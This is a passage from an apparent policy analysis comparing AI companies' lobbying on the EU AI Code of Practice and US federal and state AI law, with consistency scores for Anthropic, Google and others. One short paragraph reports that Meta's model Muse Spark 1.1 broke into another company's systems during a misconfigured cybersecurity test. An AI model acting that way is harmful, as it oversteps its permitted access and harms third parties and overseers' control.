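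The two messages differed mostly in emphasis, but on chips they came close to conflict. In March Anthropic asked for a lower cap on the chips that buyers in "Tier 2" countries could order without a licence under a Biden administration rule. Most EU member states, including Poland and Portugal, were in that tier. In July Anthropic told Europeans that AI would help them compete "on the global stage", without mentioning that it had wanted to make advanced chips harder for many of them to buy. The Trump administration had abandoned the rule in May, so the request no longer had any practical effect.

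Anthropic's change of vocabulary is a mild form of audience-dependence. Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave each audience the reason most likely to persuade it. But OpenAI also criticised European rules in Washington and then offered them to California as a substitute for state law. Anthropic did not attack European regulation in any of its 2025 American documents discussed here.

### Rules that Anthropic already met

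Critics explain Anthropic's consistency more simply, saying that it supports rules it already follows. Jones observed in March 2025 that a federal testing rule "wouldn't change much for Anthropic", because the company had already let the American and British governments test a model voluntarily. Anthropic wrote that the Code's frameworks built on its own policy, and that SB 53 would "formalize practices" it already followed. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors.

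In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A legal requirement would stop a company from gaining an advantage that way. Anthropic also noted that the bill exempted start-ups and smaller companies.

The reply is a strong answer to the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had similar safety policies, so SB 53 would have given Anthropic little advantage over its largest rivals, and the small companies that Sacks said he was defending were exempt. But the same facts make the endorsement weaker evidence that Anthropic acted on principle, because the law required little of it beyond giving up the freedom to abandon its own policy. That freedom matters more to a company that revises its policy often.

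Anthropic's requests that went beyond its existing obligations are more informative. It said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards than SB 53 required, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. It also opposed the White House on the moratorium on state AI laws and on H20 chip sales to China while trying to sell AI to the federal government, and it has since made political donations in support of its policy views. These choices carried some risk, although a reputation for safety helps Anthropic attract staff and customers.

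### Whether the position held in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went well beyond transparency. It proposed requiring frontier developers to undergo independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The government could block or deter the release of a dangerous model and impose fines linked to worldwide revenue. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The AI Act presumes systemic risk at the same computing threshold, which is a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Linking fines to worldwide revenue also follows the European pattern.

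Amodei justified the change by citing new evidence, above all Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. This fits Anthropic's position in its March 2025 submission that evidence of critical risks should lead to required testing. Under the framework, Congress could preempt state law only by passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

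A leak in October cast doubt on that commitment. *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also have preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

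Hashim also points out that the draft never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Thirteen months earlier, Anthropic had told California that regulators should be able to update their rules. This is a clearer contradiction than anything in Anthropic's 2025 statements about Europe and America.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that since 2024 the company had said Congress should override state AI safety law only with "a very strong federal standard". He described the draft as a translation of the June framework for a small number of congressional offices and promised to revise the preemption clause. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply in detail and objects that the draft was not a very strong standard. *Anthropic to revise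 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Cimino's account of the principle matches what Anthropic said publicly in 2025, but the draft did not meet that principle. Without the leak, anyone relying on public statements would have missed the difference.

Amodei published new proposals on 30 November, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, so the criticism that it favours rules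 it already follows partly applies here too, but a limit on the speed of AI research would constrain its main business. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside the company, so the proposals were probably not designed to please everyone in Washington.

A week later Amodei addressed the leaked bill in a post, reproduced in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He promised to support all five measures and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum for the states. He conceded that the draft's preemption clause had been too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill. He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation.

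Anthropic therefore kept its public position from 2025 and made it stricter, but the one legislative text known to have come from the company was weaker than that position. At the state level, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months.

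### Anthropic on the six matched questions

The scores below follow the same rules as OpenAI's.

| Question | EU score | US score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | +1 | +1 | Agreement |
| Disclosure | +1 | +1 | Agreement |
| Outside testing | 0 | +1 | Explained by law |
| Copyright | 0 | blank | No evidence |
| Penalties | blank | +1 | No evidence |
| One rule-maker | blank | +1 | No evidence |

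The first two agreements are based on what Anthropic wrote in July and September about rules that are similar enough to compare. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that safety frameworks and their publication recur in both American state bills and international rules. Anthropic asked for public visibility in both the EU and the US, so the comparison on disclosure does not mix publication with confidential reporting.

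Anthropic scores zero on outside testing in Europe because it accepted the Code's independent evaluators by signing but did not discuss them in its statement. It scores zero on copyright there for the same reason. The American copyright cell is blank because the AI Progress coalition's filing on the subject does not count as a member's own statement. Anthropic listed SB 53's monetary penalties among the bill's achievements but did not comment on European fines. It preferred a single American standard, subject to the condition about state law, and made no comparable request of the EU.

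Anthropic's three scored pairs have gaps of 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for OpenAI on four pairs. If the signature counted as full support, Anthropic's average would be zero. With so few pairs, the difference between the averages matters less than the companies' positions on binding safety frameworks, which Anthropic endorsed in both the EU and the US and OpenAI endorsed in neither.

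Scoring the leaked bill would not change Anthropic's average, because preemption falls under the question about one rule-maker, and there is no European position on that question to compare. The most serious reason to doubt Anthropic's consistency is the difference between what it told the American public and what it gave American lawmakers.

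## Google's objections to the Code it signed, with Microsoft and Amazon compared

On 30 July 2025, three days before the duties for model providers began, Google announced that it would sign the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic had praised the text when they announced their decisions. Google used much of its short announcement to criticise the Code, though it signed in full, without opting out of any measures, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) notes. The company had already made similar complaints to the German government in February and to the White House in March.

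### What Google asked of Washington

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is dated 13 March, the same day as OpenAI's submission. In it, Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention" to AI's risks and too little to the harm bad regulation can do.

Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models". It wanted a national framework focused on security in their place, but did not say what the framework should require of developers. Meyer (2025) observed in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that Google, unlike OpenAI, was open to federal regulation as long as the rules dealt with specific uses of AI and did not blame developers for misuse.

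Google argued that responsibility should fall on whoever controls a given step. A developer often can't see what its customers do with a model, so it should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". It should instead give them the documentation they need to meet their own legal obligations.

On copyright, Google defended fair use and other countries' exceptions for text and data mining. It said these allowed training on publicly available works "without significantly impacting rightsholders", but gave no evidence for this.

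Google also wanted the US government to oppose compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy a product, or show attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. It cited the EU as one place considering overly broad requirements. It asked officials to use commercial diplomacy to deter foreign governments from restricting American AI, and to put strong digital trade rules into future agreements.

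### The home-government testing proposal

Google's most distinctive request was for an international norm of "home government" testing, which it called "test once, run everywhere". A developer whose model had capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government on a narrow, scientifically rigorous assessment. Other governments would accept the result under reciprocity agreements and let the developer enter their markets without further government evaluations.

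Meyer summarised the proposal as a norm under which only the home government could evaluate a company's models in depth. Google's wording is narrower. It covers national-security capabilities, does not mention private evaluators, and would make foreign governments' tests unnecessary without forbidding them. Still, a regulator that agreed to accept the American result would have little left to test in those areas.

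There are good reasons for such a norm. Governments have classified knowledge about weapons that private testers lack, and the details of a dangerous capability are more likely to leak if more governments examine it. But the home government of all seven companies is the United States, and Google wanted US technical evaluations for major AI risks to be voluntary. The EU would therefore have had to rely on tests that it did not control and that a developer could decline, although a developer that declined would presumably not have benefited from reciprocity.

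The proposal resembles OpenAI's later request that California treat signatories of the Code as compliant with state law. Both companies wanted one authority to accept a process run by another. Google's version was more demanding in one respect, because developers would have had to undergo a test instead of qualifying by signing the Code.

### The same complaints in Germany

In February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the draft Code a "step in the wrong direction" (Nover, *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*). Germany's public lobbying register lists six papers on the Code that Google's German subsidiary sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025).

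One of them, the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, went to the finance ministry on 17 February. In it, Google objected that the second draft went beyond the AI Act and EU copyright law. It called the rules on third-party opt-outs "unworkable", opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments, and said that detailed disclosures would expose trade secrets and create security risks. It also complained that writing reports every six months would keep essential staff from their main work.

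Google made nearly the same objections to the ministry and to Washington, but adapted its case to each. It warned the ministry about the burden on carmakers, chemical companies, banks and insurers, all important to the German economy. A month later, it promised Washington a "golden era of opportunity".

The subsidiary also sent the digital ministry a longer paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, on 25 February. Several model providers, unnamed in the paper, endorsed it but cautioned that it might not fully express each company's views. It is therefore weaker evidence of Google's position than a paper of Google's own, but still relevant because Google chose to send it.

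The companies wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only if a provider lacked the necessary expertise and could not show that its model posed no additional risk. Their example of missing expertise was an assessment that required sensitive national-security information. Sixteen days later, Google gave Washington much the same reason for government testing, saying the government had "unique expertise" in national security, weapons and cyber threats.

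### What Google accepted by signing

In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it hoped the Code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to good AI tools. It said the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first version. It remained concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

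Google's complaint about approvals is hard to interpret because general-purpose models don't need a regulator's approval in the EU. Google may have meant the steps the Code requires before release, but it did not say so.

The other complaints are easier to compare with what Google signed.

| Google's position in early 2025 | What applies under the final Code | What Google gave up by signing |
|---|---|---|
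| Outside assessment should not be mandatory | An independent evaluator before release, with two exceptions | Most of its position |
| Reports every six months take up too much staff time | Updates roughly every six months for the most capable models | Nearly all of its position |
| Disclosure can expose trade secrets | An unredacted framework and a detailed model report for the AI Office | Much of its position, in return for confidentiality |
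| Publication can help attackers | Published summaries, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Very little |
| Other governments should accept the home government's tests | The AI Office can evaluate models under the Act, whoever has signed | Nothing |

The last row is the most relevant to the home-government proposal. The AI Office's power doesn't depend on the Code, so Google could sign it and still argue that Europe should accept American test results.

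Some of the Code's measures would fit such an arrangement. Samwald and colleagues say that signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and may be able to rely on international standards. Their text also requires a company's framework to describe whether and how governments influence its decisions to release models. These measures do not oblige the AI Office to accept an American test in place of its own.

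Google made a real concession on private evaluators, whom the home-government proposal does not cover. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can release a model without first using an outside evaluator only if the model is "similarly safe" to one that complies with the Code, or if the signatory cannot appoint anyone suitably qualified. In February, the companies behind the joint paper had also called deep access for evaluators a "red line", by which they meant access to a model's internal workings and "non-restrictive" access. Signatories must now let evaluators use the version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to what the companies opposed, but a company could provide that version through an interface without handing over the model itself.

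Google's warning about a roadmap for attackers is a weak objection to the Code, because most technical details go only to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the Act. This doesn't fully address the concern about trade secrets, since information can leak from a regulator. Google accepted this risk when it signed, but repeated the objection in the same statement.

### A constant objection and a compliance choice

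Google seems to have objected consistently while choosing to comply, rather than taking conflicting positions. It complained about copyright and trade secrets to a German ministry in February, to the White House in March and to the European public in July. If Google had been fitting its views to its audience, it would probably have dropped these complaints in July, when it was addressing the regulator that would soon supervise it.

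Google called parts of the draft "unworkable" and later promised to carry them out. That would count as a contradictory claim of fact if the text had stayed the same, but the drafters revised it twice before Google signed. For example, Google had objected to vague checks on datasets acquired from others, and the final crawling rules don't cover such datasets. The drafters kept a requirement to recognise widely used opt-outs besides robots.txt, so some of the problem may have remained. But by July Google no longer called the opt-outs unworkable. It said only that departures from EU copyright law could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe.

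Google was less open about its lobbying in Washington. In its July statement, it told Europeans that it would work with the AI Office and be an "active voice" for policies that support innovation, but it did not mention that it had asked the US government to deter foreign governments from restricting AI. The two aims are compatible.

OpenAI left out its similar request when it addressed Europeans. But unlike OpenAI, Google made the same argument about European rules to each American audience, and it also criticised those rules openly in Europe.

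### The 2026 proposal for a federal regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) is dated June 2026 on its cover. It refers to Trump's 2 June order on early access to models, so Google must have finished it after that. The paper shows how the company's position developed, but it isn't evidence of what Google wanted in 2025.

In the paper, Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include independent directors and company representatives. Google modelled it partly on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

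Each frontier developer would publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had done so. Independent auditors would check adherence once a year, give the company a chance to respond to their findings, and then report confidentially to the FARO. At first they would review only whether a company had followed its own procedures. Audits against substantive safety standards could begin once those standards existed.

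This was a considerable change from March 2025, when Google asked for preemption and voluntary evaluations and proposed no binding duty for frontier developers. In the joint paper it sent to Berlin that February, Google had asked the Code's drafters to remove assessments of whether companies were following their frameworks, on the grounds that these resembled compliance audits and diverted resources from reducing risk. Sixteen months later it was proposing annual audits for the same purpose. Google had plainly become more willing to accept outside checks, though the reversal is less sharp than it looks because the joint paper had also suggested a yearly schedule instead of a six-monthly one.

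Google said safeguards were needed because models had recently become more capable in cybersecurity and biology. The low additional cost may also have influenced its position, since it already had a safety framework and had been subject to the Code's commitments for almost a year. An industry-funded regulator with company representatives on its board would also give Google more influence than it has over the AI Office.

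Google still wanted the federal government to take the lead on frontier models, although it said it had supported state laws requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. It still considered training on public web data fair use. It also kept the central idea of its testing proposal, hoping other countries would sign agreements under which a model verified by the FARO would be "automatically verified" in their jurisdictions.

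A month later Google signed a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, and again objected to part of it. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026), the company's head of EU policy supported the code's aim but warned that overlapping labels and disclosures could confuse people. Google had given Washington the same warning about "label fatigue" in June, while asking Congress to require watermarks such as its own SynthID.

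### Google on the six matched questions

The scores below follow the same rules as before, with Google's stated objections in place of the neutral default.

| Question | EU score | US score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 0 | −1 | Explained by law |
| Disclosure | −1 | −1 | Agreement |
| Outside testing | 0 | +1 | Explained by law |
| Copyright | −1 | −1 | Agreement |
| Penalties | −1 | −1 | Agreement |
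| One rule-maker | blank | +1 | No evidence |

The US score on safety frameworks is inferred from Google's preference for industry protocols and its opposition to "regulatory checkpoints" on model development, because Google did not discuss compulsory frameworks directly.

Outside testing is also difficult to score. Google asked the US government to help build a private evaluation industry, but wanted government tests to be voluntary. In Europe, it opposed compulsory assessment in February and then signed a code that generally requires it, so the European evidence is mixed. Google's positions differ because the United States had no federal equivalent of the Code's requirement. Treating the February objection as decisive would give Europe a score of −1 and widen the gap, but it would mean comparing a statement about compulsory testing with one about voluntary testing.

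On copyright, Google defended existing law against new restrictions in both the EU and the US. Unlike OpenAI, it did not attack the EU's opt-out system itself in its American submission. On penalties, that submission and the joint paper agree only that developers should not be held responsible for what customers do with a model. Neither document shows what Google thought of fines for a developer's own breaches.

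The gaps on the five scored pairs are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.4. If the signature counted as full support for the Code's requirements, the gaps would be 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0, an average of 1.2. Google would then look much less consistent than OpenAI or Anthropic, only because it signed the Code while stating its objections.

### Microsoft

Microsoft also lobbied against parts of the Code before signing it. Its German subsidiary sent the economics ministry papers on the second and third drafts in February and April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

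The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, and the joint paper that Google sent two weeks later share an identical sentence that begins "Overly detailed technical documentation expectations raise significant concerns". Microsoft was therefore probably one of the unnamed companies behind the joint paper, or at least shared its drafting with them.

In April, Microsoft argued in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that outside assessment should be voluntary. It said that the Act allows internal or external testing and that few outsiders were qualified to assess these risks. The final Code partly meets this objection by making an exception for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator. The drafters kept harmful manipulation on the list of risks that every signatory must assess, although Microsoft wanted it removed,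 arguing that this risk depends mostly on how companies build and use products based on a model.

Microsoft's public tone was friendlier than Google's. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July that the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement (The Star, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025). On 31 July Nanna-Louise Linde, who heads its European government affairs, said that Microsoft was signing to build trust in its models, support European AI and demonstrate its compliance with EU law. She added that the Act was complex and "would benefit from simplification", CIO Dive (2025) reported. She did not repeat the specific objections from April, so her statement gave less detail about Microsoft's reservations than Google's announcement gave about its own.

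The record of Microsoft's US positions is limited. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarises its Action Plan submission as asking for more electricity, better access to government and publicly funded data, AI training for workers, and laws against deepfake fraud. Meyer reports that Microsoft also wanted more countries to be able to import American AI chips without a cap, which would have suited a company with data centres around the world.

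None of these requests shows Microsoft's US position on the six matched questions. Access to government data, for instance, is a different issue from training on copyrighted books. PYMNTS does not list preemption among Microsoft's requests, but its summary is short and may have left it out. In Europe, Microsoft objected in its papers and then chose to comply by signing, as Google did, but there is too little American evidence to classify its positions across the two jurisdictions.

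### Amazon

Amazon's positions are even harder to compare. PYMNTS reports that Amazon asked Washington to speed up nuclear power and transmission projects, train workers, move federal agencies to the cloud and promote international standards that would make countries' AI rules compatible. The last request partly resembles Google's reciprocity proposal, but it does not specify who would test models or whether any test would be compulsory.

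In Europe, the clearest evidence of Amazon's position is that the Commission lists it as a full signatory, but the list gives no reasons. Amazon belongs to trade groups that took more detailed positions, but these don't count as its own. Amazon therefore has no scored pairs, and its signature isn't enough to show whether its positions were consistent or in conflict.

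## Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

The AI Act gave every provider a reason to sign the Code, whatever its view of the law. Meta and xAI faced the same duties, maximum fine and starting date as the five full signatories, but Meta rejected the whole Code and xAI accepted only one of its three chapters.

European law therefore did not determine whether a company signed. All seven companies were answering the same Commission about the same text, so the split must come from differences between the companies. Two cases are too few to separate a company's beliefs from its commercial interests, but later events make some explanations less likely than others.

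### Kaplan's reasons for refusing

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, opposed the Code long before it was finished. At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, he called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" and said it created "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*). A month earlier, eight digital-industry lobby groups had complained to the Commission that the draft added requirements that were not in the Act.

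Kaplan announced on LinkedIn on 18 July that Meta would not sign the Code. He wrote in the post, quoted by TheFly, that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act, and he cited a letter in which European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

Legal uncertainty is a strange reason for refusing to sign, because the Commission offered the Code as the more certain way to comply. Kaplan did not name any unclear provisions, though there were some. In October 2026, the Commission was still explaining how signatories should divide responsibility for risk among their executives. His objection makes more sense if Meta feared that a regulator could hold it to a specific promise more easily than to the Act's general wording.

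His claim that the Code goes beyond the Act was better supported. But Google had raised the same objection with the German government in February and still signed the Code, so the objection alone can't explain why Meta refused.

By July, Kaplan had stopped calling the text infeasible, and his post did not mention open models. The drafters had revised the Code twice since his speech in Brussels and may have addressed some of his concerns, but he did not say whether they had.

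### The European companies' letter

The letter Kaplan cited came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a campaign led by the investment firm General Catalyst. Its signatories asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, covering both the rules for high-risk systems, then due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" but did not dispute the law's principles, as RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* points out.

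The letter is poor support for refusing to sign the Code. The companies wrote it before the Commission published the final text, and they were complaining partly that they did not yet have this "much anticipated" document. They took no position on what the Code should contain.

Kaplan also seems to have been careless about who signed. He counted 44 businesses and named Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP. The initiative's list is longer and includes Airbus and BNP Paribas, but not Bosch or SAP. It lists Siemens Energy, a separate company from Siemens.

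Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two European developers that publish the weights of some of their models, signed the letter asking for the delay, and both appear on the European Commission's list of full signatories to the Code. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model.) A company could therefore want the Act postponed, publish model weights and still sign the Code. However, both companies are much smaller than Meta and may have had more to gain from the Commission's goodwill.

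The Commission refused the delay. IAPP reports that Poland had suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting in June, that the Czech Republic wanted a pause of at least two years, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had considered some form of postponement. The Digital Omnibus later gave the companies part of what they wanted, but it did not postpone the duties that mattered most to Meta, those on model providers.

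### What Meta asked of Washington

Meta devoted most of its Action Plan submission in March 2025 to defending open models such as its own Llama. It called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer, which obtained the document from the company. Meta argued that export controls on open models would let DeepSeek and other Chinese developers set the standard that the rest of the world builds on.

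An obvious weakness of this argument is that anyone can download an open model, including people in China. Platformer notes that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention. Meta could reply that Chinese developers had capable open models by then, so restricting American ones would lose the United States foreign users without depriving China of much.

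Meta also asked President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. American courts decide what counts as fair use, so an order could have stated the administration's view but not settled the question. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta supported federal preemption of state rules and warned that fragmented laws would make compliance harder.

Kaplan's Brussels speech and this submission were less than six weeks apart, which makes them the best pair of statements in Meta's record for comparing its positions in the EU and US. In both, Meta asked governments to leave open models alone, but like OpenAI and Anthropic, it changed its appeal to suit the audience. Kaplan told Europeans that the Code would hold back "Western" models, while the company promised Washington "American AI dominance".

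### A principle or an interest in open models

Meta had defended open models well before DeepSeek gave it a new argument. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta lobbied EU institutions in 2022 and 2023 to limit the AI Act's safety rules and sought exemptions for open-source systems. In March 2024, Meta told the US government that openness leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market" (Meta, 2024). Later that year, it opposed California's SB 1047, objecting to the bill's pre-release risk assessments.

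Meta's position was therefore stable across several years in both the EU and the US. That stability can't show whether Meta was acting on principle, because as long as its best models were open, it would have made the same requests whether it believed in openness or simply profited from it.

The open-source label also has legal value in Europe, because the AI Act relieves providers of free and open-source models of some of the documentation required by Article 53. In April 2025 the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025) warned the Commission about how misused labels could affect enforcement of the Act. The Initiative, which promotes open-source software, does not consider Llama open source, because Meta restricts its use.

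The exemption would not have helped Meta with its most advanced models because, as The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* explains, it does not apply to models with systemic risk. Kaplan's complaint about hurdles therefore had some basis. The Act treats an advanced open model much like a closed one. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them and has little idea what people do with them. This makes it harder to carry out the Code's commitments to keep assessing a model after release.

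Meta's interests changed in April 2026, when it released its new flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. This change makes it easier to test the two explanations. Meta still did not sign the Code, even though open release, if it had been the obstacle, no longer applied to the model most likely to attract the AI Office's attention.

Meta then argued for openness again. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay arguing for American open-source AI and against a handful of companies controlling powerful systems. Fortune (2026) reports that on the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In September it released the more capable Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to make it open.

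Muse Wonder followed in October. Meta said the model matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work, but again did not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had opened a small model and kept its flagship closed.

Meta's actions in 2025 seem to reflect self-interest more than a belief in openness, though openness explains much of what the company said. Zuckerberg's argument against concentrated control applies most strongly to the most powerful models, which are the ones Meta has hesitated to open. Meta may believe in openness but hold back models that might be dangerous, as its safety policy allows. That would not explain why it still rejected the Code when its flagship model was already closed.

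### Meta's safety framework and the government reviews

Meta published its first safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, in the same week as Kaplan's speech in Brussels. In it, Meta promised not to release models it judged high-risk, and to stop developing those it judged critical-risk, if it could not reduce the danger. The policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. These promises closely resemble the most important one in the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

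Meta therefore could not credibly call the central idea of that chapter unworkable, but it refused to make the promise to a regulator. OpenAI insisted on voluntary commitments in the United States alone, whereas Meta insisted on them in both the US and the EU, as far as the law allowed.

In April 2026 Meta replaced the policy with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta said it had evaluated Muse Spark extensively under the new framework before releasing it. A signatory could also have rewritten its policy, but would have had to send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

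By June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models to the US government for security review before release. Officials had been pressing it by email, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), citing the *New York Times*. A Meta spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, as Quartz (2026) also reports.

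On 4 August Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others at a White House meeting on the new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The companies that attended agreed to the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The report does not establish that Meta also signed the testing agreement with CAISI that officials had been seeking in June.

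Meta refused the voluntary Code in Brussels but accepted a voluntary framework in Washington. This is not a conflict in the sense used here, because the two arrangements differ in almost every term. The Code comes with a binding statute and years of reporting, while the American framework involves only a short review before release. Meta accepted scrutiny of its closed models under a framework that, according to Nolan's sources, appears to exclude the open-weight models it had spent years defending.

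The political pressure was also greater. In the same month that officials were emailing Meta, the administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide in response. Meta had good reason to think that a harsher request might follow the polite one. Its agreement shows that the company will accept government review under some conditions, but not that it had come to favour such review.

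In the week of that meeting, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that Irregular, an outside firm, had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access by mistake. Meta was therefore already using outside evaluators. By refusing the Code, Meta avoided its five-day reporting deadline and has only the Act's general duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

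### xAI's split decision

xAI announced its decision on X on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began. It said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. The other parts of the Act and the Code, it added, contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions were "clearly" an overreach. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the statement and notes that xAI did not answer a question from Reuters about the other two chapters.

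xAI's statement is short but more precise about its objections than Kaplan's, which rejected the Code as a whole without saying which chapters he objected to. xAI distinguished the part it could support from the parts it could not, and signed only that part.

xAI did not say which transparency requirements would harm innovation, and it is not obvious how confidential record-keeping would do so. Its objection to the Copyright chapter is easier to understand, because the chapter's limits on crawling can reduce the supply of training data.

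Compliance costs are a poor explanation for xAI's choice, because the chapter it signed requires far more work than the two it rejected. xAI may sincerely have believed that only severe risks should be regulated. It may also have cared more about protecting its training data than its testing methods. These motives are compatible, and the American record contains some support for each.

### Musk's support for SB 1047

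In August 2024, Elon Musk backed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill in California, writing on X that supporting it was "a tough call" but that the state "should probably pass" it. He added that he had argued for more than 20 years that AI should be regulated like other technologies that could endanger the public. The Future of Life Institute quotes the post and records opposition to the bill from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

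SB 1047 resembled the Code's safety chapter and was stricter in some ways. Musk's support for the bill is therefore consistent with xAI's decision to sign the chapter eleven months later, under a different legal system.

Musk's post warrants caution because he was speaking for himself, and saying "probably" is much weaker than campaigning for the bill. He was also in a legal dispute with OpenAI, which the bill would have burdened. But it would have burdened xAI as well, and Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded the company. His post is better evidence of a real view than support for a law already in force would have been.

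### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used for training. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were valuable because they were not public, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company based its case on three amendments to the US Constitution. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), it argued that the law was too vague and took valuable property without compensation. It also claimed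 that the law violated its right to free speech, by which it meant a right not to make the disclosure, Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) explains.

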